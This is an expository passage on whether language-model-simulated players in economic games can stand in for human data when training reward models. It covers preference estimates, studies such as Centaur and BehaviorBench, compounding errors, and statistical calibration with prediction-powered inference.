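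In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) changed the dictator game to estimate β more precisely. Their dictators chose between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing and both players receiving £x, with x running from 0 to 20. Keeping the money is worth 20 − 20β to the dictator, and the equal outcome is worth x, so a dictator indifferent at x has β = 1 − x/20. Someone who switches to the equal outcome at about £14 each has a β of about 0.3.

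For the responder in the ultimatum game, accepting a share m is worth m − α(1 − 2m), where α is aversion to being behind. Rejecting is worth zero. At the lowest acceptable share the two are equal, which gives

α = m / (1 − 2m)

| Lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 2 |

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being behind (α) at least as much as being ahead (β). A dictator who splits equally must have a β of at least 0.5, and therefore an α of at least 0.5, and as a responder would reject any offer below 0.5/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 25%. GPT-4o split equally and accepted an offer of 1%, a combination that the theory rules out for people.

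Older models show the same tendency. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted the formula to several models of the GPT-4 generation, after checking that each could calculate the players' payoffs. The models were generally more averse to being ahead than people are, and less averse to being behind. Llama 2 13B was an exception because it rejected every offer. No value of α can describe that behavior, since under this theory nobody rejects an offer of half or more.

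Fehr and Schmidt's assumption describes people in general, and some individuals may not fit it. Blanco and colleagues had the same 72 people play four games and found that the theory predicted the group's choices fairly well but individual choices poorly. Their average estimates were 1.18 for α and 0.47 for β, as quoted in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*. An occasional person may well play like GPT-4o, but a training set made up entirely of such players would misrepresent what people value.

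The reward model would also learn to give punishment low scores. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that in a two-player game, a player who is behind will pay one dollar to punish the other if doing so reduces the other's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars. With an α of 0.5, the reduction must be at least three dollars, which is what a dollar of punishment took away in Teo's public-goods game. The minimum rises to nine dollars with an α of 0.125 and 101 dollars with an α of 0.01. A reward model with GPT-4o's apparent preferences would therefore score almost any costly punishment of a free rider as a mistake. Yet Fehr and Schmidt show that, under some conditions, the threat of punishment from a few players who dislike inequity can give a selfish majority a reason to contribute.

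### When a developer's own training comes back

Training a reward model on an aligned model's choices reuses the original raters' preferences and can amplify them. In the earlier example, a one-point preference for cooperation and a training penalty of 0.5 raised a base model's cooperation from 40% to 83%. If the developer uses the aligned model's choices as simulated human data, the Bradley–Terry model converts that 83% into a reward difference of 1.6. The raters' one-point preference has grown by more than half without any new information about people.

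Training the same base model on the new scores raises cooperation to 94%, and another round raises it to 99.4%. With a penalty of 1, cooperation instead falls from 64% in the first aligned model to 55% in the second, because the base model's tendency not to cooperate outweighs the raters' preference for cooperation. In both cases the result depends on the base model, the original ratings and a training setting. Using another company's model replaces these with that company's choices, and cooperation varies widely between different developers' models.

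Changing the prompt may not remove the influence of alignment. Shapira and colleagues told models to predict what a human would do in bargaining and price negotiation, and base models still predicted better than their aligned versions in 105 of 108 comparisons. With a selfish persona in the prompt, base models did better in 100 of 106. A base model would be a less circular source of simulated choices, but an accurate simulation of human behaviour would still include free riding.

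### Players and judges

A developer can also ask a language model to judge choices instead of making them. A simulated dictator picks only one amount, so if it always gives 50 tokens out of 100, its choices don't show whether 40 is better than 10. A judge can rate every possible gift, including those it would never choose as a player. The British raters scored giving £4 about 0.8 points higher than giving £1. A reward model needs this kind of difference when none of the outputs it compares is an equal split.

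A model's judgements may not match its play. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 handled gambles differently when it played a person of a given age than when it advised one. It became less averse to losses when it played a teenager, but as an adviser it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers or middle-aged people. These were choices about risk, so they don't show how the same change of role affects fairness, but they are a reason to test a model's judgements separately from its play.

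Alignment trains models on what people approve of, so it also affects how they judge other players' choices. This is a smaller problem when the goal is to learn what people find acceptable than when it is to learn what they do, so an aligned model might be a reasonable substitute for human raters but a poor one for human players. A developer could check by having a model rate the same 11 divisions of £10, for both human and AI dictators, and comparing its ratings with the human ones. A model whose training text ended before September 2025 couldn't have memorised the results.

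### The case for simulated data

Simulation can supply situations that rarely occur in human experiments. Of the 875 ultimatum offers that Fehr and Schmidt pooled, only about 33 (3.8%) were below a fifth of the pot, which is very little evidence about how people respond to such low offers. Experimenters can partly solve this by asking each responder in advance about every possible offer, as Blanco and colleagues did, but they can't do so for every combination of payoffs, group sizes and histories that an AI agent might meet.

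Human ratings are expensive to collect at that scale. The norm study recruited 2,708 people, who each rated 11 options. Based on the fees and bonuses in the instructions, it cost at most about £3,000 before platform charges, or 10p per rating. But because hundreds of people rated each option, the study produced average ratings for only 55 different cases. At the same price, ten human ratings for each of 100,000 cases would cost £100,000. A model could rate them for much less, but if its ratings had a consistent bias, adding more of them would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

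The case for simulation is strongest when a developer doesn't want an AI agent to behave like the average person. The developer may want the agent to contribute to every common project and never exploit a generous partner, even though many people do otherwise. A simulated subject told to follow that rule can write examples of it, and it doesn't matter that they differ from typical human play. The developer has to justify the rule separately, because the examples aren't evidence that people want it.

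Someone also has to check what the rule implies in unusual cases. When told to care only about equality, two of the four models that Horton and colleagues tested destroyed both players' payoffs. This followed the instruction, but a developer who wanted fair conduct would probably have preferred the models to leave the payoffs intact.

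## What has happened when models were trained on simulated or human play?

### Predicting people from simulated players

*Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a program trained only on simulated players could predict what people do. In its game, a traveller plays ten rounds with a travel agent, which is a simple program. Each round, the agent sees seven scored reviews of a hotel and shows the traveller the text of one. The agent earns a point whenever the traveller goes to the hotel. The traveller earns a point for going to a good hotel, with an average score of at least 8, or for staying away from a bad one. There are six agents with different fixed strategies, such as always showing the best review, so travellers have to work out how far to trust each one.

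The human data came from a mobile app, on which 210 people made 71,579 decisions in 2022. For the simulated data, five chat models from 2023 and 2024 played the same game using one of eight short personas, such as an optimist or someone who cares about location. The researchers trained small prediction programs on either the human or the simulated data and tested them on 100 people not in the training data. The table shows how often the programs trained on simulated players predicted a decision correctly.

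| Source of training data | 64 players | 1,024 players | 4,096 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 72B | 77.1% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.1% | 77.3% | – |
| Chat-Bison | 73.7% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 75.7% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.0% | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Review sentiment only | 76.4% | 76.7% | 76.6% |

A program trained on 512 or more players simulated by Qwen-2 predicted people better than one trained on 110 real people. This is the best result so far for simulated play as training data, but it compares a large simulated sample with a small human one, and Qwen-2 was the best of the five models.

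The last row of the table comes from a much simpler simulation, in which a language model estimated the score behind each review and the simulated traveller went to the hotel if the estimate was high enough, whatever the agent had done before. At 1,024 players, three of the five models produced worse training data than this rule. The programs therefore learned mostly how people respond to a good or bad review, and playing the whole game gave Qwen-2 an advantage of only about two percentage points. Adding players didn't improve a poor simulator's data either, since Llama 3 8B's were no more useful with 4,096 players than with 64.

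Persuasion games may be a favourable case for other reasons. Every round has a correct answer, and the traveller never has to share money or decide whether to punish a free rider. A simulated traveller that reads reviews well and aims for the correct answer will often do what a person does, whereas a dictator game has no correct amount to give. The agents were also the same in training and testing.

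The programs trained on simulated players were also less well calibrated than those trained on people. When a well-calibrated program gives a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Accuracy measures only whether the option the program rated more likely was correct, so a program can be accurate even if its probabilities are very wrong. A reward model turns choice probabilities into scores, so such errors would distort its rewards. Training on simulated and human players together gave the best calibration and was more accurate than training on human players alone.

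The 110 people's decisions were even more useful for improving the simulator. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, which had produced the worst data, on those decisions and then had it simulate new players. A program trained on these simulated players reached 80.1% accuracy, better than with any untrained simulator. Adding the 110 people's decisions to the program's training data didn't raise its accuracy, but it cut the average calibration error from 0.15 to 0.08.

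The simulator seems to have learned from people, among other things, how to react to past rounds. When the researchers let it see only the last one or two rounds, the play it generated became less useful as training data. Among the five untrained models, those whose choices depended on past rounds in a more human way produced better data, while those that reacted to the reviews in a more human way produced worse data. Five models are too few to establish either pattern.

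All five simulators were chat models. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart later found that base models usually predicted people's play in persuasion games better than aligned models did, so a base model might have been a better simulator.

A smaller check used persuasion games between a buyer and a seller who writes free text. Programs trained on 1,024 games between language models predicted human buyers better than programs trained on 72 games with human buyers, but only when they were given at least four past rounds. The human test set had only 90 games, in which buyers said yes almost 12 times as often as no.

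### Rewards from a language model's judgements

In an early test with the ultimatum game, Kwon, Xie and colleagues used a language model's judgements as the reward for a simple learning program that played the responder (*Reward Design with Language Models*, 2023). They described the game to GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), gave it examples of responses that an imaginary user liked or disliked, and asked whether the program's latest response fitted the user's preferences. The program received a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

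The researchers invented the users' preferences. One user rejected anything below 30% of the money, another rejected anything below 60%, and others rejected unfair offers below $10 or $100. With ten examples, GPT-3 did about as well as an ordinary classifier trained on the same ten. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the classifier, which couldn't read the explanation, got much worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on average and the trained responder's fell by about 29, so errors in the reward carried over almost directly to how the responder played.

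This shows that a language model can apply a stated preference to new offers. It can't show whether people hold that preference, because Kwon and colleagues scored the responder against their own rules, not human play. GPT-3 perfectly applied one of these rules, which they call inequity aversion, by rejecting any split other than exactly half, including those that favour the responder. Fehr and Schmidt's players never reject a split that favours them.

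*AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a more general attempt to replace human raters. Its simulated annotators choose the better of two answers to an ordinary instruction, and developers can use these choices to train and test methods that normally need human feedback. The annotators agreed well with human ones and shared some of their biases, such as preferring longer answers and lists. But they also had biases of their own, and training on their choices reproduced effects seen with human feedback only after the designers added noise to the choices.

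The best training settings differed between simulated and human feedback, so a developer can't assume that settings tuned on simulated annotators will work as well with people. The human feedback came from only 13 crowdworkers. The comparison involved no choices about money, so agreement between simulated and human annotators is weak evidence about fairness.

### Choices computed from a formula

A developer can also skip simulated subjects and calculate the choices that a chosen set of preferences implies. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this to produce a selfish and a moral version of GPT-4o. The selfish version was meant to maximise its own expected payoff. The moral version's formula was

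(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

with κ set to 0.5. The second part expresses an idea from Kant, that people should follow rules they would want everyone to follow.

Each version learned from 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before answering. In one example, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The example assumes that 28% of second movers cooperate after cooperation and 11% after defection. A selfish first mover therefore expects

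0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 ≈ 47 from cooperating

0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 ≈ 44 from defecting

and cooperates. A selfish second mover always defects, because 90 is more than 81. The training text contained this reasoning as well as the answer.

The table compares the results with those of 112 people from an earlier experiment. In the ultimatum game, proposers chose between an equal split and a fixed unequal one.

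| Choice | People | GPT-4o before training | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first mover | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Return money as trustee | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Propose an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |
| Accept 15 points when the proposer keeps 85 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

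Training had a large effect on the choice in the second row, where the selfish version defected every time, as intended. Prompting alone had worked less well, since GPT-4o still cooperated a lot whether the prompt described it as selfish or moral.

But the selfish version was not consistently selfish. It cooperated as first mover in all six prisoner's dilemmas, even where its own stated expectations made this a bad choice. In one of them, cooperating was worth 27.5 points under those expectations, and defecting was worth about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that their choice of training examples caused this. They had favoured payoffs for which a selfish player would act differently from players with other motives. In many of these games, a selfish first mover should cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate when moving first.

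The preferences carried over even less well to games not in the training data. A selfish trustee should never return money, but the selfish version did more than half the time. In the most unequal ultimatum game, a responder gets 15 points for accepting and 10 for refusing, so a selfish responder should accept. The selfish version always refused, while four out of five people accepted. The moral version refused 98% of the time, although Lu and colleagues' account of Kantian preferences implies that it should accept any offer.

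The training did affect behaviour outside these games. In a simulated market with two sellers, when the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, GPT-4o set the highest prices and the moral version the lowest. A few hundred calculated examples can change a model's behaviour in many settings, but only tests on games outside the training data can show whether the model has adopted the formula that produced those examples.

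Kwon and colleagues used a language model as the judge without collecting simulated play, and Lu and colleagues trained the player directly. Neither study tests the full sequence of training a reward model on simulated choices and then using that model to train a player.

### Training on human choices

The alternative is to pay for human data. The best-known model trained on such data is Centaur, which failed to reproduce human play in the 11–20 game. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2025, presented it as a general model of human cognition.

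The main dispute is about what Centaur's predictions show. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's creators see it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and treat its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it works somewhat as the mind does. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) rejects this because Centaur specifies no mechanism of thought. The paper argues that the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not, and that Centaur is therefore at best a model of behaviour.

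The objection matters in practice even if a developer looking for training data would be satisfied with a model of behaviour. A model that has only learned regularities in known experiments may be wrong about a new one, and nothing in its design shows where it will fail.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses economic games to compare 14 general-purpose models directly with six trained on human behaviour. The six are Centaur; four versions of Socrates, which were trained on social-science survey data; and OSim, which was trained on conversations, role-play and other interactions. Some of the researchers also worked on the chatbot Turing test, and both studies used MobLab players as the human baseline.

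The table shows Wasserstein distances from first-round human play, with the choices in every game rescaled to 0–100. The medians come from the published results. The behaviour-trained median for the prisoner's dilemma excludes two Socrates models that gave no readable answer.

| Role | Median, general-purpose models | Median, behaviour-trained models | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 26 | 26 | 26 |
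| Ultimatum proposer | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Ultimatum responder | 30 | 16 | 6 |
| Investor | 30 | 26 | 19 |
| Trustee | 23 | 20 | 30 |
| Public goods | 23 | 19 | 19 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 44 | 28 | 26 |

Training on human choices helps models play like people, though unevenly. In every role except dictator, the model that played most like people was one trained on human behaviour. Centaur did particularly well in the ultimatum game, but as a trustee it played less like people than most general-purpose models did.

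The dictator results suggest that the fixed equal split is still common in 2026. All nine proprietary models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had the same distance from human play, 25.8, as they would if they all gave the same amount, presumably half, every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, three Claude models seem to have made one choice every time and GPT-5.6 Sol the opposite choice. The Claude models had a distance of 57 and GPT-5.6 Sol had one of 43, which would fit if 43% of people cooperated, since a player who always cooperates would then be at 57 and one who always defects at 43. Pooling these models would produce a mixed population, but its proportions would depend on which companies' models the researcher included.

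A model could match a population's answers well and still predict individuals' answers poorly. Across all the benchmark's tasks, which also include personality surveys, Centaur ranked second of the 20 models at matching the distribution of human answers but 18th at predicting individuals. Its answers had 93% of the human standard deviation, compared with 53 to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on individual predictions and third on distributions.

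A model whose choices are widely spread can also predict individuals poorly. One small Socrates model came closest to the human distribution as investor, as trustee and in the public-goods game. But when predicting an investor's next move from that person's earlier rounds, it was off by 38 points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4.1. Its simulated players would plausibly resemble people as a group, but they would be poor examples of how one person responds to another.

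Huang and colleagues also asked each model to state the whole distribution of human choices instead of playing many times. In first-round play, the average distance from the human distribution fell from 21.3 to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 24.9 to 6.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fresh sample of the same people would differ by about 2. The result extends Capraro and colleagues' finding about GPT-4's forecasts to newer models. Centaur's distance rose from 16.9 to 32.3, perhaps because it was trained to make choices rather than describe populations.

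The researchers trained two open-weight models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 649,394 examples from games, surveys and published research. Performance improved by 46 to 63% on distributions but by only 4 to 12% on individual predictions. The test used new people, but the prisoner's dilemma was the only test game missing from training. The gains are therefore good evidence that human data can restore realistic variety in familiar games, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in unfamiliar ones.

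### Repeated training on model output

If developers train a model on simulated play and then use that model to simulate the next batch, errors can build up over the generations. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues cite studies by Shumailov and colleagues (2023) and Seddik and colleagues (2024) in which training on synthetic data made models worse. Rare choices are the most at risk of disappearing.

One reason rare choices can disappear when models are trained on earlier models' play is chance. Suppose 1% of dictators give everything away, and each generation of the model learns from 100 choices made by the one before. The probability that none of those 100 dictators gives everything away is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that copies its training data exactly will never give everything away, and later generations will have no example to learn from. A larger sample makes this much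 less likely.

The other is bias, which a larger sample doesn't fix. Suppose people reject 20% of offers in some set of ultimatum games, but a trained model rejects only 80% as often as the players in its training data. If the first generation trains on human play and each later one trains on the play of the generation before it, the first rejects 16% of offers, the second 12.8%, and the tenth about 2%.

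Adding human data to every generation changes the outcome. If a share m of the training data comes from people and x is the previous generation's rejection rate, the next rate is

0.8 × (m × 20% + (1 − m) × x)

The rejection rate settles at 13.3% when half the data come from people and at 8.9% when a fifth do. Human data therefore keep the rate from falling to zero, but even a model trained only on people would reject 16% of the time, compared with 20% for the people themselves, because mixing doesn't correct the bias in how the model learns.

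It also matters whether the human data are new. Reusing data from the same 110 people in every generation would preserve their choices but wouldn't add any kind of player missing from that group. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues found that reusing data from the people whose choices had trained the simulator improved calibration, but they trained only one generation, so their results don't show how well this would work over many.

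## Can a small human sample correct simulated data?

In statistical calibration, a researcher uses a human sample to measure the error in the simulated answers, then removes that error from the result. This can do more than mixing human data into the training set, which doesn't remove a model's bias. Hullman and colleagues contrast calibration with a more common approach they call heuristic, in which a researcher shows that a model matches people in some experiments, then treats simulated and human subjects as interchangeable in others.

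Hullman and colleagues consider the heuristic approach suitable only for exploration, such as choosing which of many designs to run with people. They urge caution even for that use, because many effects in social science are small and a slight bias in the model can fill the shortlist with false leads.

### When could simulated answers simply replace human ones?

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, identified two conditions that must hold for simulated data to replace human data without correction. There must be no training leakage, and the model's errors must not change the estimated quantity.

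A model can meet the second condition with large errors and fail it with small ones. If it gives 20 tokens too many in both versions of a dictator game, the difference between the versions is still right. But suppose people give 30 tokens to someone from their own town and 28 to a stranger, while a model gives 31 and 27. Each error is only one token and the average error is zero, but the effect has doubled from 2 tokens to 4.

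Even highly accurate labels from a model can bias an analysis. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's yes-or-no labels agreed with human labels 90% of the time. A regression on the model's labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Random errors can produce a bias of this size. If 60% of one group and 40% of another accept an offer, and a model gets a random tenth of the answers wrong in each group, it will show acceptance rates of 58% and 42%. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, a bias of 20%. Errors that differ between the groups can make the bias worse.

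Ludwig and colleagues prove that only perfect accuracy guarantees the right result for every quantity a researcher might estimate. A researcher also cannot infer the bias from other people's studies, because it varies between them. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, which covers experiments comparing versions of a product, raw model predictions recovered only 39% of the effect seen in people. In Cui and colleagues' replications, however, GPT-4 produced much larger effects than people did.

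Checking several models against one another doesn't solve the problem either. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts for each model. The estimated relation between the labels and later stock returns changed in size and even in direction depending on the model and prompt. They also point out that different models learn from overlapping text, so their errors are probably correlated and won't cancel out.

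### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known form of calibration is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Suppose 100 people play the dictator game, and a model predicts each person's gift from a description of that person. The model also predicts the gifts of 10,000 other people for whom the researcher has only descriptions. The people give 28 tokens on average, the model's predictions for those same people average 44, and its predictions for the other 10,000 average 45. The corrected mean is

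simulated mean + average of (human − simulated) on the shared cases = 45 + (28 − 44) = 29

The same sum can be written as 28 + (45 − 44), so the simulation adds only one token to the human sample's mean. The model predicts slightly larger gifts from the 10,000 than from the 100, which suggests that the human sample happened to include slightly too many stingy people. If the model predicted gifts 20 tokens larger for everyone, its averages would be 65 and 64, and the corrected mean would still be 29.

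Later versions multiply the adjustment by a number λ:

corrected mean = human mean + λ × (simulated mean on the new cases − simulated mean on the shared cases)

If both sets of cases come from the same population, the two simulated means differ only by chance, so the adjustment is zero on average, however biased the model is. It follows, according to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human data alone.

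How much precision the simulation adds depends on how closely its answers follow those of particular people. Let n be the number of shared cases and N the number of new ones. Let h be the variance of the human choices, s the variance of the simulated ones, and c the covariance between them, which is positive when the model predicts larger gifts for people who do give more. The variance of the corrected mean is

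h/n − 2λc/n + λ²s(1/n + 1/N)

A model that always gives the same answer has s = 0 and c = 0, so the variance reduces to h/n, the variance of the human mean alone. GPT-4o gave half in every dictator game, so the corrected estimate would be 50 + (28 − 50) = 28, the same as the human mean. Adding more answers of 50 would not change the estimate or its precision.

Random variation in the model's answers doesn't help either. If a higher temperature spreads the answers out but they still don't track differences between people, s grows but c stays at zero. With standard deviations of 25 tokens for people and 20 for the model, using λ = 1 would raise the standard error in the example from 2.5 tokens to 3.2. The best choice would be λ = 0, which ignores the simulation.

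In general, the best value is λ = (c/s) × N/(N + n). Substituting it into the variance gives

(h/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated choices. The table shows how many people a purely human study would need to be as precise as 100 people plus 10,000 simulated answers.

| Correlation between human and simulated choices | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
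| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 194 |
| 0.9 | 505 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of simulated answers would be worth only a third more people.

The method also works for other quantities, such as the share of dictators who keep everything. *Generation-Powered Inference for Distribution-Valued Outcomes* (2026) extends it to outcomes that are distributions.

### Gains in practice

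The gains so far have been small. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes treating human responses as the gold standard and model predictions as additional, possibly informative observations. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the result was as precise as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. By the formula for averages, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, at which even unlimited simulation would be only as precise as about 11,400 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues, also cited by Hullman and colleagues, found gains of up to 14% in two large surveys with 100 human responses, equivalent to recruiting up to 14 more people.

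Calibration works better when the task is labelling text. Ludwig and colleagues tested it on descriptions of 5,000 bills from the US Congress, using labels from trained annotators for only 250 of them. They repeated the test on 1,000 random samples for each combination of model, prompt and question. The corrected estimates were reliably unbiased and more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

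But people mostly agree on what a bill is about, while Park and colleagues found that the same person's choices in a game vary from one time to the next. If half the variance in gifts came from this variation within each person, even a perfect model of people's stable preferences would at most double the effective size of the human sample. Better models may therefore bring only limited further gains in economic games.

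Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to estimate the error would do just as well with that data alone. That depends on how much each human response costs. *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between human responses and model predictions.

The guarantees also have conditions:

- The shared cases and the new cases must come from the same population, or the researcher must be able to reweight them to match. A hundred students can't correct a simulation of the general public without such an adjustment.
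- The model must not have trained on the human answers that the researcher uses to correct it. It may have seen older experiments, so this is less strict than ruling out all training leakage.
- "Unbiased" means right on average over many repeated studies. One sample of 100 people can still be unrepresentative, and the correction will then be wrong too.

### What carries over to reward models

These results concern averages and other estimated quantities. Both Hullman and colleagues and Ludwig and colleagues apply them to research findings, so extending them to reward models is an inference, and some extensions are much safer than others.

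Calibration is safest for testing a finished reward model, because the model's rate of agreement with people is an average. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) addresses the closely related problem of evaluating programs that sort cases into two classes. Suppose a reward model prefers the same option as the simulated subjects in 90% of 10,000 pairs. On 200 other pairs that people have also judged, it agrees with the simulated subjects 91% of the time and with the people 70% of the time. The corrected estimate of its agreement with people is 90 + (70 − 91) = 69%.

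Calibration can also correct the choice shares that a developer turns into rewards. If 99% of simulated subjects prefer option A but the corrected human share is 60%, training on the corrected share reduces the reward difference implied by the Bradley–Terry model from 4.6 to 0.41.

The corrected share implies that about 39 of every 100 simulated choices should change from A to B, but it doesn't show which individual labels to change. Ludwig and colleagues' approach, as Hullman and colleagues describe it, comes closest to correcting single answers. The researcher uses the shared cases to predict the model's error from features of each case, then subtracts the predicted error from each simulated answer. GPT-4o always gives 50, while people give 28 on average, so this correction could turn every simulated gift into 28. The average would be right, but every example in the training data would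 show a choice that few people make.

An average correction can also fail to fix errors that differ between games. If a model gives 10 tokens too many in half the games and 10 too few in the rest, the average error is zero and the correction changes nothing, although every label is wrong. The developer could estimate a separate error for each type of game, but each estimate would then use data from fewer people.

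Another possibility is to correct the training objective instead of the labels. In *Generation-Powered Inference for Distribution-Valued Outcomes*, the correction applies to the slope of a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. A developer could try to minimise

loss on simulated choices + (loss on human choices − loss on simulated choices for the same cases)

For a reward model fixed in advance, this equals, on average, the loss on human choices. But during training, a flexible reward model could lower its loss by inflating the reward differences in the few cases that people had judged. Where a person chose A and the simulated subject chose B, the Bradley–Terry loss makes the part in brackets equal to −(r(A) − r(B)), which keeps falling as the reward difference grows. The statistical guarantees assume samples large enough for the quantities being estimated, and a few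 hundred human choices are probably too few for a model with billions of parameters.

How well any of these corrections works depends on how well the human sample covers the situations in which the developer will use the reward model. A correction measured in one role may not work in another. GPT-4o gives about 22 tokens too many as dictator, but subtracting 22 from the $1 it would accept as responder gives −$21, an impossible amount. In Bin Tareaf's repeated public-goods game, a human sample from only the first round would show little to correct and would leave the larger errors in later rounds uncorrected.

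A researcher can get coverage by defining the whole family of games in advance and drawing the human cases from it at random, as Manning and Horton did. Egami and colleagues' version of calibration lets some cases have a higher chance of being drawn than others, if the researcher knows those chances and weights the cases accordingly. If people judge one in ten low offers and one in a hundred equal splits, each judgement of a low offer counts for ten cases and each judgement of an equal split for a hundred. A developer could therefore collect more human choices where errors would do the most harm.

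Training may also lead an AI agent into situations outside the family of games that the developer sampled. As the agent learns to earn high scores, it will make offers and provoke responses that differ from those in the original games. The developer can test whether the correction still holds only by collecting new human choices in those situations.
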